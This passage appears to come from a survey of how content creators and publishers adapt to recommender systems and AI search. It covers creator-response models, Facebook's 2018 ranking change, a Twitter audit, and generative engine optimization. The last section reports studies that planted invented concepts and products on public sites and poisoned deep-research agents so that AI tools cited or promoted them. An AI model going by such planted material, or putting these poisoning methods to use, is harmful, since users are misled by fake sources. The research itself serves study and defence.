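*Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* proves a version of this for a single user who prefers mainstream content, when errors are large enough to hide that preference. With a fixed catalog, any penalty above a threshold is best, and the threshold grows in proportion to the catalog's size. When creators respond, the best penalty has an upper limit that grows only slightly faster than the square root of the catalog's size, so in a large enough catalog the best penalty is smaller than it would be with a fixed catalog. For a user who prefers niche content, a small penalty is generally best whether or not creators respond. The advice to regularize less therefore depends on most users preferring mainstream content, which the paper argues is typical of large platforms.

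The paper also tested this on taste vectors derived from real ratings. In each simulation, ten creators started from randomly chosen items and kept making small changes that increased their rewards. The ranges below cover four ways of rewarding the creators.

| Ratings used | Items shown to each user | Best penalty, fixed catalog | Best penalty, creators respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2–0.4 |
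| MovieLens | 5 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2–0.3 |
| Amazon Instant Video | 5 | 0.5 | 0.1–0.3 |

Further simulations used more creators, Amazon's digital music ratings or another way of extracting features. The best penalty was smaller with responsive creators in 30 of 32 comparisons and the same in the other two. Having no penalty gave much worse results in some simulations, so the results support a lighter penalty rather than none.

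This is consistent with Frankel and Kartik's finding that a learner should make less use of data that people can manipulate. For example, when borrowers fake their behavior, the lender's data becomes less informative, so the lender should rely on it less. The creators here don't manipulate the ratings. They make whatever the estimate rewards, so a more accurate estimate leads them to make better content.

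### Retraining to reward variety

A platform can also choose its estimates with creators' responses in mind. *Performative Recommendation* (Eilat and Rosenfeld, 2023) does this to make content more varied. Platforms usually add variety by reordering recommendations so that similar items don't appear together, but this doesn't change what creators make.

In this model, each creator moves its item toward the average estimated taste of the users who might see it. The penalty for moving is *α* times the squared distance moved. If an item starts at (1, 0) and its audience's average taste is (0, 1), the creator moves it to (0.20, 0.98) when *α* is 0.1, but only to (0.97, 0.24) when *α* is 2.

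Several sets of estimated tastes may rank current items about equally well but lead creators to change their items in different ways. Each time the platform retrains, Eilat and Rosenfeld's method predicts how creators would respond to each set. It then chooses one that ranks current items accurately and would also make future items less alike. The method can't make items less alike if they all have exactly the same potential audience and creators can change them without effort or expense, because creators then all make the same item.

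The researchers tested the method on data from Yelp, a review site, with 236 users, 1,520 restaurants and simulated responses over ten rounds of retraining. When changes were easy to make (*α* = 0.1), retraining for accuracy alone reduced variety by about 40%, and reordering the results helped only a little. The new method kept variety at or above its original level with almost no loss of accuracy. When the researchers accepted a ranking score about 13% below the best possible, variety quickly doubled. A simpler method that rewarded variety among current items kept only about 80% of the original variety for the same loss of accuracy. When changes were harder to make (*α* = 2), the simpler method eventually matched the new one.

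The platform has to keep rewarding variety. When the researchers stopped rewarding it after five rounds, variety fell immediately. Variety in this study means only that restaurants have different features, so the results don't show that diners were happier.

That model keeps users' tastes fixed, and its conclusions can change if tastes shift. *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2024) assumes that users' existing likes and dislikes grow stronger, while creators move toward the users who respond well to them. If the recommender has even a small chance of showing any creator to any user, everyone ends up in one group or in two groups with opposite tastes. Platforms that show a few random items to add variety would therefore lose variety in the long run, though the theorem doesn't establish how quickly. Showing users only their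 closest matches can prevent this. For example, with 100 creators and recommendations limited to each user's top ten, ten separate groups can last indefinitely.

### What creators know, and whether they behave this way

Many of these models assume that creators know a lot. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (2026) assumes that publishers know the whole ranking function, so that its results depend on the ranking method rather than on how well publishers guess. Real publishers mostly see only who ranked first. According to *Competitive Retrieval* (2024), earlier theoretical work found that publishers who don't know the ranking function can reach an equilibrium by copying previous winners. Raifer, Raiber and colleagues (2017) ran ranking contests for *Information retrieval meets game theory*, and participants did much the same, gradually making their documents more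 like those of earlier winners.

The models also simplify costs. Creators in *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* can change their content for free. Those in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model all face the same costs, although a comedian and a news team would find different changes expensive. Jagadeesan and colleagues expect differences in cost to make specialization more likely. None of these studies measured creators' costs the way Björkegren and colleagues measured the cost of changing phone behavior in Kenya.

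Some evidence suggests that creators respond to recommenders. Jagadeesan and colleagues cite research showing that musicians changed the length and structure of their songs in response to Spotify's algorithm and payments. In *User Welfare Optimization in Recommender Systems with Competing Content Creators* (2024), Yao, Liao and colleagues cite studies in which creators chased trends. They argue that creators do this partly because, unlike the platform, they can't see what all users want. Creators also build on their past work and experience, so they tend to make small changes and keep the ones that work.

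Creators who change their content in small steps can get stuck in an outcome that is worse for users. Yao and colleagues simulated five creators and five users, with one user in the center and the other four around it. Users would do best if each creator served a different user, which is also an equilibrium. But the creators all started in the same area, and two of them ended up competing for the central user while two of the outer users had nobody serving them.

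Yao and colleagues propose that the platform give more weight to users whom current content serves poorly, either in its recommendations or in what it pays creators. In a three-week test on a large short-video platform, this increased engagement and content variety by statistically significant amounts. It is the only test on a live platform among these studies, but it doesn't show that users were better off, since engagement can rise even when satisfaction doesn't. Three weeks is also a short time for creators to change what they make, so part of the gain may have come from showing existing videos to different people.

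## Ranking by engagement at Facebook and Twitter

The creators in the models above move toward whatever a platform rewards. Internal Facebook documents that former employee Frances Haugen disclosed in 2021 describe publishers and political parties doing the same after the company changed its ranking in 2018. The documents record how suppliers reacted to a real change, but they aren't enough to separate its effects from everything else that was happening in politics and the media. A later audit of Twitter measured the effect of ranking much more precisely, but only for posts that already existed.

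### What Facebook changed in 2018

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its News Feed would favor posts likely to start conversations, especially among friends and family. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018) warned that Pages (the accounts of publishers and businesses) whose posts drew few reactions or comments could lose the most reach. Suppliers therefore knew roughly what the new ranking would reward.

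Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented the change as good for users, citing research that talking with friends is better for people than passively watching videos. The company also had a commercial reason. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article about the documents, reports that comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017.

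Facebook measured the success of the change in points. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment or reshare earned 30. Multipliers then adjusted the score according to whether the people involved were friends, strangers or members of the same group. In an invented example, before the multipliers, a family photo with 200 likes and five significant comments would earn 350 points, while a post that started an argument could earn 1,370 with 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 40 significant comments.

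Facebook got much of what it wanted. Time spent on Facebook fell, as the company had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed, and the number of daily users mostly rose in tests. In repeated surveys that summer, however, many users told Facebook their feeds had gotten worse.

### How publishers and parties adapted

In the fall of 2018, Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that the new ranking favored divisive posts. A BuzzFeed list mocking things white people say had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many of them from people criticizing the post or arguing about race. Meanwhile, BuzzFeed had trouble finding readers for its articles on self-care and animals. Peretti wrote that staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform." BuzzFeed had its own interest in complaining, since its traffic had fallen 13% in the first half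 of the year. But Facebook's data scientists took the complaint seriously and concluded that the heavy weight on reshares was giving angry voices more reach.

An internal report from April 2019 describes similar complaints from political parties. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told the researchers that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works."

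Public data only partly support the Polish account, because they give better evidence that the rewards changed than that the parties changed in response. Dominik Batorski, a founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, analyzed the parties' posts for a Washington Post article that Stars and Stripes (2021) republished. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts had done well before. But the opposition party Civic Platform had already turned more negative in 2015, after losing elections, and the governing Law and Justice party's main page became more positive after 2018. The analysis covered only official pages, and much of the fighting took place elsewhere.

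Some suppliers built large audiences entirely by reposting material that had already gone viral, then often switched to misinformation or financial scams. Facebook employees called this "manufactured virality." According to TIME's *Facebook Employees Found a Simple Way To Tackle Misinformation*, pages that used the tactic accounted for 19% of all views of Pages but 64% of views of misinformation on Pages.

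### What the company answered and altered

Facebook denied that a ranking change was the source of the world's divisions. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, cited research showing that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, acknowledged that people would exploit the algorithm, as they would "any optimization," and said a team was working to limit the harm.

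One of that team's targets was a boost for posts that people were likely to share or comment on further down a chain of reshares. In tests, a smaller boost for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020. According to an employee's memo, Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend it widely if it would materially reduce "meaningful" interaction. After the same round of proposals, employees set aside a plan to demote pages that used manufactured virality. Stone told TIME that early results hadn't shown a significant effect and that researchers were free to continue.

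Facebook also reduced the weight of the angry reaction in stages, from five points to zero by October 2020. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and graphic violence and were just as active as before, according to Nieman Lab (2021). The reduction fits Frankel and Kartik's advice to rely less on data that people can manipulate, although Facebook stopped using the signal entirely. Halving the scores of posts that its systems classified as harmful had worked less well, because a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion was still enough to put them at the top of a feed.

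### A model of quality and tricks

The Facebook documents mostly concern bad posts crowding out good ones, but a post can be both well made and manipulative, such as a carefully reported article with a sensational headline. Immorlica and colleagues model creators who choose both how much quality to provide and how many tricks to use. Suppliers in the click-bandit could change only their click rates. Immorlica and colleagues' model leaves out the choice of subject, though Acharya, Vangala and colleagues (2024) find in *Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* that creators seeking engagement each concentrate on a single feature.

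In Immorlica and colleagues' main example, an item with quality *q* and tricks *g* is worth

*q* − *g*/*t* + *α*

to a user, where *t* is the user's tolerance for tricks and *α* is the value of an item made with no effort. Among the items that the user wouldn't refuse as worse than nothing, the platform shows the one with the most engagement, *q* + *g*. Each unit of quality costs the creator 1, each unit of tricks costs *γ*, which is less than 1, and a recommendation is worth 1.

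Suppose there are two creators and every user has *t* = 1 and *α* = 1. Tricks raise engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators use them first. An item with one unit of tricks and no quality is worth nothing to the user, and any more tricks would drive the user away unless the creator added quality. An item with 1.2 units of tricks needs 0.2 units of quality, and one with 1.5 needs 0.5, so the higher-quality items also contain more tricks.

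Immorlica and colleagues prove this first result for any equilibrium in which tricks take some effort or money and all users have the same tolerance. If tolerance varies, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of user, but not necessarily across the whole platform.

Their second result is that making tricks harder can lower the quality of what users consume. No creator will put in more than 1 unit of effort, because that is what a recommendation is worth. If tricks take no effort, a creator can make an item with one unit of quality and two units of tricks. If each unit of tricks takes 0.5 units of effort, the most engaging item a creator can make has 1.33 units of tricks, which take 0.67 units of effort and leave only 0.33 for quality. The proof covers this linear example, again with equally tolerant users, as long as an item made with no effort isn't too unpleasant. Immorlica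 and colleagues suggest that platforms could raise quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then put less effort into working out how to game them.

The third result is that engagement ranking can leave users worse off than random recommendation. If the platform chooses at random among acceptable items, creators gain nothing from extra quality or tricks, so they make items that take no effort and are worth 1 to each user. Engagement ranking rewards tricks that use up this value. Solving the example for its equilibrium gives these averages.

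| Cost per unit of tricks | Quality of the item shown | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| 0.75 | 0.03 | 0.19 |

When tricks take more effort, quality falls here, but users are better off because both creators sometimes use few tricks. This weakens the case for publishing the formula if the aim is user welfare. Random recommendation produces no quality, but it still leaves users far better off than engagement ranking does in any row of the table.

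The third result requires all users to have the same tolerance and an effortless item to have positive value for them. If its value is zero or negative, users get zero value under either method. Immorlica and colleagues also studied two groups of users with different tolerances, in a version of the model based on watch time. They found cases where engagement ranking did better when the tolerances were fairly close, and cases where random recommendation did better when they were far apart.

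The model also assumes that users can judge an item before consuming it. Readers usually discover that a headline was misleading only after they click, so their freedom to leave may restrain real publishers less than it restrains the creators in the model.

### Testing the first result on Twitter

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in data from *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), which surveyed Twitter users about tweets in their own feeds. They measured tricks by how angry the reader thought the author was, from 0 to 4, and quality by the number of "favorites," Twitter's likes. The table shows the correlation between the two, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that angrier tweets always have more favorites.

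| Tweets | Engagement-ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.131 | 0.086 |
| Political | 0.092 | 0.138 |
| Not political | 0.048 | 0.004 |

All the correlations are positive, and only the last could easily be due to chance. But they are weak. Immorlica and colleagues suggest this may be because people use the anger scale differently. A bigger problem is that favorites are a form of engagement. Anger could attract favorites, and so produce a positive correlation, even if angry tweets were no better than calm ones. The data are consistent with the first result but provide little independent support for it.

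### The audit of Twitter's ranking

Milli and colleagues tested whether Twitter's algorithm showed people what they wanted. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US users who installed a browser extension. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed (the chronological feed). The user then answered questions about all the tweets in random order, without being told which feed each came from. The next table gives the main differences between the feeds in standard deviations, which measure how much answers about the chronological feed varied.

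| Engagement-ranked feed compared with chronological feed | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own political opponents | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

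Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but they liked the political tweets it chose less than the tweets they would have seen in date order. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. So the extra time didn't mean that people valued the political tweets they saw.

The researchers also simulated a feed based on users' stated preferences. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets as 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the user wanted to see more like it, and kept the ten with the highest scores. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed reduced anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and increased happiness.

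Much of the political improvement came from showing users fewer tweets from their political opponents. The new feed had less hostility toward users' own side, but about as much toward their opponents as before. Breaking ties against hostile tweets, instead of at random, greatly reduced hostility without showing users more from their own side. The small pool of tweets may have affected these results, since Twitter's algorithm had chosen about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from opponents if more had been available. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

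Both feeds drew on tweets that people had already written, so the audit gives good evidence about what the algorithm selected, but not about what people would have written under another ranking rule. If people had already learned that anger spreads, the chronological feed would have been angrier too, and the table would understate the algorithm's full effect. The algorithm may also have influenced whom users followed. Nobody had a chance to tailor tweets to the stated-preference feed, so the audit can't show whether that feed's advantages would last.

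A 2023 study by Andrew Guess and colleagues found that the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram had no significant effect on users' political polarization over up to three months. Milli and colleagues note that this study also didn't cover changes in what people post.

### Changing what the platform measures

If engagement rewards tricks, a platform can try to rank by something closer to user welfare. In the example with two creators, ranking by quality alone would eliminate tricks and give users 1.67 on average. Immorlica and colleagues show that ranking by quality can even produce more engagement than ranking by engagement when users' tolerance for tricks varies enough. But a platform can't observe quality directly, so it has to use a substitute, such as survey answers.

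In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking target from relevance to meaningful interaction, and suppliers adapted to the new target. The company had anticipated some of this. Mosseri said that Facebook would continue to demote "engagement-bait," posts that goad people into commenting, but a post about race can draw many comments without asking for them.

The company later changed the target again for political posts. *Political Content in Feeds* (Stepanov and Gupta, 2021), a log that Facebook's parent company, Meta, updated until 2025, describes tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares and more to predicted negative feedback. Users in the tests reported seeing less content they didn't find valuable, and Facebook reduced the weight on comments and shares worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023, it was giving more weight to surveys about which posts people found informative, meaningful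 or worth their time. The log doesn't report whether publishers or parties changed what they posted.

Survey answers are harder to fake than comments. Anyone can comment on a post, but the platform decides whom to survey and about what, so a supplier with a few hundred fake accounts would rarely get to rate its own work. But the platform has to predict most of the answers, as YouTube does, and suppliers can target whatever the prediction relies on. If calm, detailed posts tend to get good answers, a publisher could copy the tone and length without doing the reporting. New survey answers would eventually correct the predictions if the platform kept collecting them and retrained its model.

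Ranking by users' stated preferences can also reward the wrong posts, even when users answer honestly. In the Twitter audit, it left hostility toward users' opponents almost unchanged. A party that posts attacks to please its supporters might do just as well under this ranking, and a party that tries to reach the other side might do worse.

Platforms can also let users set their own preferences. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook introduced a chatbot prompt in October 2026 that lets users add or remove interests in plain language. Suppliers can't easily change these requests, but they can try to match them. If many people ask for gardening videos, suppliers have a reason to present other material as gardening. Requests also give the platform little information about quality, because good and bad gardening videos both match.

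### How feeds rank in 2026

The largest feeds still use engagement, usually alongside other signals. X relies on predicted engagement, and YouTube also uses predicted survey answers. On Facebook, Meta uses likes, comments, reshares and views to predict what will be meaningful to each user, and it offers controls such as unfollowing a Page or choosing favorites.

Meta has also partly reversed its special treatment of politics. After the company changed its approach again in January 2025, *To Evaluate Meta’s Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* asked whether it would restore the rewards for comments and shares that it had removed for sensitive topics. Meta's *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated that September, says the company will treat political posts more like other posts and rank them using "direct and indirect signals." It doesn't give the signals' weights,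 so publishers and researchers can't tell from it how much a comment on a political post now counts.

Some governments would rather limit algorithmic ranking. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, reported that Australia's government was moving to make chronological feeds the default. In a US poll described in YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm*, 46% of people preferred chronological feeds and 26% preferred algorithmic ones, but the heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds by 44% to 38%. Suppliers can't use engagement to rank higher in a chronological feed, but they can still take up more of it by posting more often.

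## Web pages written to be cited by AI search

Publishers on Facebook compete for a place in a long feed, but an AI search tool such as ChatGPT or Perplexity usually gives one written answer with a limited number of sources. A publisher that the answer leaves out may reach nobody. *GEOHunter* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites official figures showing that more than 700 million people in China had used generative AI services by mid-2026, and that 76% of them used the services to answer questions.

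Suppliers have responded with generative engine optimization (GEO), writing or editing content so that AI systems retrieve, cite or recommend it. GEO can help readers, for example by putting a product's specifications where people can find them, but some suppliers use it to promote products that don't exist.

### From a question to a cited answer

Most AI search tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search engine has just fetched. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual steps. The system turns the user's question into search queries and fetches candidate pages. A reranker scores the pages for relevance and credibility. The language model then writes an answer from the best-scoring passages and cites some of them.

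Learned preferences affect this process in two places, one of which is retrieval. Many systems match pages to the question by comparing vectors, much as a recommender matches items to users. A page that closely follows the wording of a likely question can therefore score well regardless of its quality. According to *Position* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), commercial GEO firms use language models to generate many likely questions and then write material for each.

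Suppliers can also influence how the answer is written. Because of its training, a language model draws more on some passages than on others, and statistics, quotations and a confident tone can all make it more likely to use a passage. Careful work often has these features, but anyone can add them to a page.

A page can fail at any stage. The search engine may not fetch it, the model may read it without citing it, or the answer may cite it but use none of its claims. Studies of generative engine optimization (GEO) measure different stages, which is partly why their results differ.

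### What rewriting a page achieves

Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term GEO in a 2023 study. They had a language model rewrite web pages in nine ways, such as adding quotations or using simpler language, and found that some of these edits made a page considerably more visible in AI answers. They mainly measured visibility by counting the words in the sentences that cite a page, giving more weight to sentences near the start of the answer.

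In *Beyond the Vacuum*, Sourirajan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeated the nine edits with two newer models. Each question came with five pages, so an unedited page scored about 20 out of 100. The table shows some of the results.

| Change to one of the five pages | Score with gpt-oss-120b | Score with Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 20.2 |
| Add statistics | 23.1 | 22.4 |
| Add quotations | 22.0 | 22.6 |
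| Use a more authoritative tone | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Repeat keywords | 20.5 | 21.7 |
| Use more technical terms | 21.4 | 19.5 |
| Combine edits to suit the page and its rivals | 32.6 | 29.6 |

None of the nine original edits added more than about three points, and technical terms helped with one model but not the other. The last row shows Sourirajan and colleagues' own method, a language model trained to read all five pages and choose among 32,768 combinations of edits. It added 9 to 13 points, so weak results from single edits don't show that GEO as a whole is weak.

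These tests give the model all five pages, so it always reads the edited one. Sourirajan and colleagues describe a later benchmark, SAGEO Arena, in which pages must first pass retrieval and reranking. Edits that worked without those steps often failed there.

Gains also shrink when competitors make the same edits. C-SEO Bench, a 2025 benchmark by Puerto and colleagues, found this by varying the share of competing pages that used GEO. Gains shrink because the sellers are dividing a fixed total, which is 100 points in the figures above. If one of five sellers adds statistics and rises from 20 points to 23, the other four fall to about 19 on average. If all five add statistics, each gets about 20 again, even after paying for the rewriting.

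In 2024, Nestaas and colleagues described this kind of competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Each seller benefits from manipulating the model whatever the others do, but when they all do it, the answers get worse for everyone. Nestaas and colleagues tested their methods on live AI search tools using dummy websites. Of the five academic studies reviewed by Wen and colleagues, this was the only one that used live tools. The dilemma is less harmful when the edits add something useful. If all five sellers publish accurate battery tests, none of them gains an advantage, but shoppers learn which battery lasts longest.

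### Planting a concept that doesn't exist

Liu and colleagues tested whether someone with ordinary accounts on public websites could get new material into AI answers. They first put 120 questions to ten AI tools and recorded 17,211 citations. Each tool's 20 most-cited sites accounted for between 20.5% (DeepSeek) and 70.8% (Baidu's Wenxin) of its citations. Some tools favored their owners' sites. For example, Wenxin took 24.4% of its citations from sites owned by Baidu, almost 14 times the share other tools gave those sites. Many frequently cited sites accept posts from the public, and 15 of the 22 publishing platforms the researchers tried had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

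The researchers then posted articles on three topics: an invented concept, an opinion on a widely discussed subject, and an invented product. Each article contained distinctive phrases or numbers so the researchers could recognize its claims in an answer. The percentages below cover answers from the day a tool first cited the articles, and exclude tools that never cited them.

| Topic | Tools that cited the articles within a week | Answers that cited them | Answers that repeated their claims |
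|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Opinion | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented product | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

Across all tools, topics and days, 17.5% of answers cited the articles and 7.5% repeated their claims.

Search Engine Journal's report on the experiment, *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026), shows that the tools mostly did not cite the other topics. All four English-language tools (ChatGPT, Google AI, Grok and Perplexity) cited the invented concept, but only Perplexity cited the opinion articles and none cited the invented product. DeepSeek cited nothing on any topic.

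Invented concepts are the easiest to get cited, because a search for one finds no other pages. Liu and colleagues tried ten more invented topics, including foods, places and products. At least one tool cited the posts or repeated a claim from them for nine of the topics, and none did for the tenth. A company selling a real product has to compete with existing pages about its rivals, so these success rates probably overstate what it could achieve with the same few posts.

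Where the researchers posted affected citations more than how much they posted. They wrote five pairs of matching articles about little-known places, and put one of each pair on a site the tools often cited and the other on a site the tools rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site appeared in answers first every time. On the most successful of the rarely cited sites, the researchers needed 20 posts before any appeared in answers, and 40 posts on a self-hosted blog received no citations within a week.

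So the tools gave a new account much of the influence the site had earned through other people's posts. Resnick and Sami's influence limiter, by contrast, gives newcomers almost no influence until their ratings have proved useful.

The researchers deleted all the articles after 11 days, but ByteDance's Doubao was still citing them four days later. The researchers also paid a GEO vendor $14 to promote an invented research topic. The vendor published 13 posts within 28 minutes, and Doubao cited one of them and repeated its claims within an hour of delivery. This was a single purchase, so it doesn't show how often such services succeed.

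Other people have run similar tests. Marketplace's *How easy is it to game AI search results?* (2026) describes a researcher who invented a deodorant brand and got ChatGPT to recommend it over real products. Another researcher, Osmanovic Thunström, posted fake papers about an invented condition called bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström told Scientific American, in *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, that the papers were attributed to a nonexistent university and included a statement that the whole paper was made up.

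NDTV reported that chatbots still presented the condition as real and that researchers in India cited the fake papers in a journal article. The chatbots began changing their answers after Osmanovic Thunström publicized the test. A company running a paid campaign has no reason to reveal it, so operators can't rely on such corrections.

### Research agents that return to the same pages

Deep-research agents run many searches and combine the results into a long report. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, found that an agent's searches often lead back to the same few pages, so one bad source may still affect the report. They gave three open agents 176 questions on 11 topics. Pages that the public can add to, such as Reddit threads and Wikipedia articles, made up 17–23% of what the agents retrieved. One agent retrieved the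 same YouTube video for all 11 questions in a set of product comparisons.

The researchers then simulated adding a small promotion to one of these recurring pages by altering the search results before they reached the agent, leaving the live web unchanged. When agents received the altered search snippet, 38–51% of the reports mentioned the promoted product or business. The rate was 30–53% when agents read whole Reddit threads in which the added text made up at most 4% of the content. In a separate test with 460 questions about high-risk supplements, a change to one page led agents to recommend a fake compound 10% of the time.

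OpenAI's and Google's research agents run their searches on company servers, so the researchers could not test them in the same way. But they found that 12.1% of the citations in Gemini Deep Research's reports went to user-generated pages, which suggests it could be vulnerable too.

None of the defenses tested in the study worked without making the reports worse. Excluding all user-generated pages blocked the manipulation but also removed the firsthand experience that makes such pages useful. Simple tests for unusual text did not reliably find the planted passages or the reports they affected. The site's moderators may be better placed to notice manipulation. After early publicity about the study, moderators of a Reddit forum on medical supplements recognized that their forum was a target and changed their practices.

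### A paid network in China

Planted tests show what is possible, but not how common GEO is or whether paying for it works. Tang and colleagues studied a commercial operation in China. They ordered two articles about a fictitious company from a GEO vendor and noted which accounts published them. They then found more accounts by searching for the names of other companies that these accounts promoted. They counted an account in the network if it showed signs of coordination, such as posting about the same client within a day of at least two other accounts.

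This search found 3,755 accounts on three platforms. The researchers studied 1,985 of them in detail and classified 466,357 of their articles as paid promotions. A person checked 153 of the classifications and agreed with 89% of them, so the total is approximate. Most of the clients sold ordinary goods and services. On the video platform Bilibili, the accounts had a median of nine followers, so they probably had few human readers.

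The network increasingly published ranked lists that put the client first. These lists made up 16% of promotions on its main Bilibili accounts in 2024 and 57% in 2025. They suit AI search because they are already written as answers to "Which brand is best?" When Tang and colleagues asked Wenxin to rank road-bike brands, it described a hierarchy of "one king and four queens" in two of three attempts. The "king" was a client that the network had promoted in 1,185 articles. Of the 98 sources behind Wenxin's answers, 51 had the brand or the hierarchy in their titles.

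The researchers asked nine assistants, including ChatGPT and Gemini, questions the network's articles targeted. Accounts in the network had written 4.5% of the cited pages that the researchers could retrieve. The share was 20% when they counted every page that matched one of the network's articles or mentioned the client, although that count includes some genuine coverage. Both figures apply only to topics the network was trying to influence, so its share of all AI search citations must be much lower.

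In a second set of questions, eight assistants mentioned the network's clients in 52% of answers and the leading brands in the same categories in 68%. The 52% is high for little-known companies, but the researchers did not know how often the assistants would have mentioned them without the campaign. A company that pays for GEO may also advertise elsewhere or have a good product, and either could lead assistants to mention it.

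Chinese law requires advertising to be identifiable, and these articles look like independent advice. In March 2026, a national consumer-rights broadcast showed a GEO service getting major assistants to recommend a fictitious product within days. China's internet regulator then began a campaign against AI misuse, including malicious GEO. Tang and colleagues note that officials have acted against individual vendors and articles but have not described the networks that produce them. Wen and colleagues want AI search tools to disclose commercial influence in the answer itself. This would be difficult because the tool receives only the text of a page, with no record of who paid for it.

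### Being cited without being recommended

A citation doesn't necessarily bring in customers. In June 2026, Ray observed in *Why Calling Yourself The Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google appeared to have separated the pages it cites from the brands it recommends. Ray warned that many brands could help their rivals by publishing lists that rank themselves first. Such a list names competitors, so a search tool can use it as evidence that they are worth comparing, and then recommend one of them.

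Liu and colleagues found a similar gap for their invented product. Tools that cited the articles about it seldom repeated the articles' claims. The gap was smaller for the invented concept. A model may rely less on a source when it can draw on plenty of other material, although the researchers note that the topics differed in several ways.

This separation could be a useful defense, because a self-published list is good evidence of what a company sells but not of which company is best. It doesn't seem to be universal, since Wenxin cited the bike articles and repeated their ranking.

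### A game of citations

Publishers in these studies gain from citations, but rewriting a page can also take it away from what its author wanted to say. *Learning Dynamics of Strategic Publishers in Generative AI Ecosystems* builds a game around this tradeoff. It represents each page as a point, and publisher *i* receives

*u*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ − *λ*ᵢ*d*ᵢ,

where *r*ᵢ is the publisher's share of the citations, *d*ᵢ is the squared distance between its current page and its original one, averaged over the coordinates, and *λ*ᵢ is the cost of drifting. The answer is also a point. It blends the platform's own knowledge with the average of the *k* pages closest to the question, and the platform assigns citations according to how close each page is to the answer.

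In AI search, a publisher that edits its page to match the answer may also change that answer, whereas in ordinary search publishers write to match a fixed question.

Suppose the page closest to the answer gets the whole citation. Three publishers have pages on a line from 0 to 1, all three original pages are at 0.5, *λ* is 1, and the answer is the average of the three current pages. If the pages are now at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the answer is 0.6 and the publisher at 0.6 gets the citation. The publisher at 0.5 can then move to 0.65, halfway between its rivals. This moves the answer to 0.65 as well, so the publisher wins the citation, and its penalty for leaving its original page is only 0.15², or about 0.02. The publisher at 0.6 can respond by moving to 0.675, halfway between the other two, and the publisher at 0.7 can then move to 0.6625. The pages soon become almost identical, but the citation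 keeps changing hands because some publisher can always gain more than 0.75 by moving again.

This example has an equilibrium, in which each publisher keeps its original page and gets a third of the credit. But publishers who keep improving their own position may never reach it.

Other cases have no equilibrium. Suppose there are five publishers with a *λ* of 1, one with an original page at 1 and the others at 0. They can't all settle on the same page, because each would get a fifth of the citation, worth 0.2, but at least one would have to move halfway or more, which costs at least 0.25. If they all keep their original pages, the answer is 0.2 and the four publishers at 0 share the citation. One of them can then move to 0.25, the average of the other four pages. That moves the answer to 0.25 as well, and the publisher gets the whole citation for a cost of about 0.06. The paper proves that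 in games like this one, some publisher can gain by moving, whatever the arrangement. This happens because the reward is all-or-nothing, so a tiny edit can turn no credit into full credit.

Two gentler rules spread the credit. Softmax gives each page a share proportional to *e*^(−*βD*), where *D* is its distance from the answer and *β* controls how strongly closeness counts. The linear rule gives each of *n* publishers

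1/*n* + *m* × (the other pages' average distance − its own distance),

where *m* is at most 1/*n*. The table compares the rules when one of five pages is at a distance of 0.1 from the answer and the other four are at 0.3, with *β* = 1 and *m* = 1/5, the values in the paper's main simulations.

| Citation rule | Closest page's share | Do publishers settle? |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 100% | Rarely in simulations, and some games have no equilibrium |
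| Softmax | 23% | Always in simulations that used every page, but not guaranteed |
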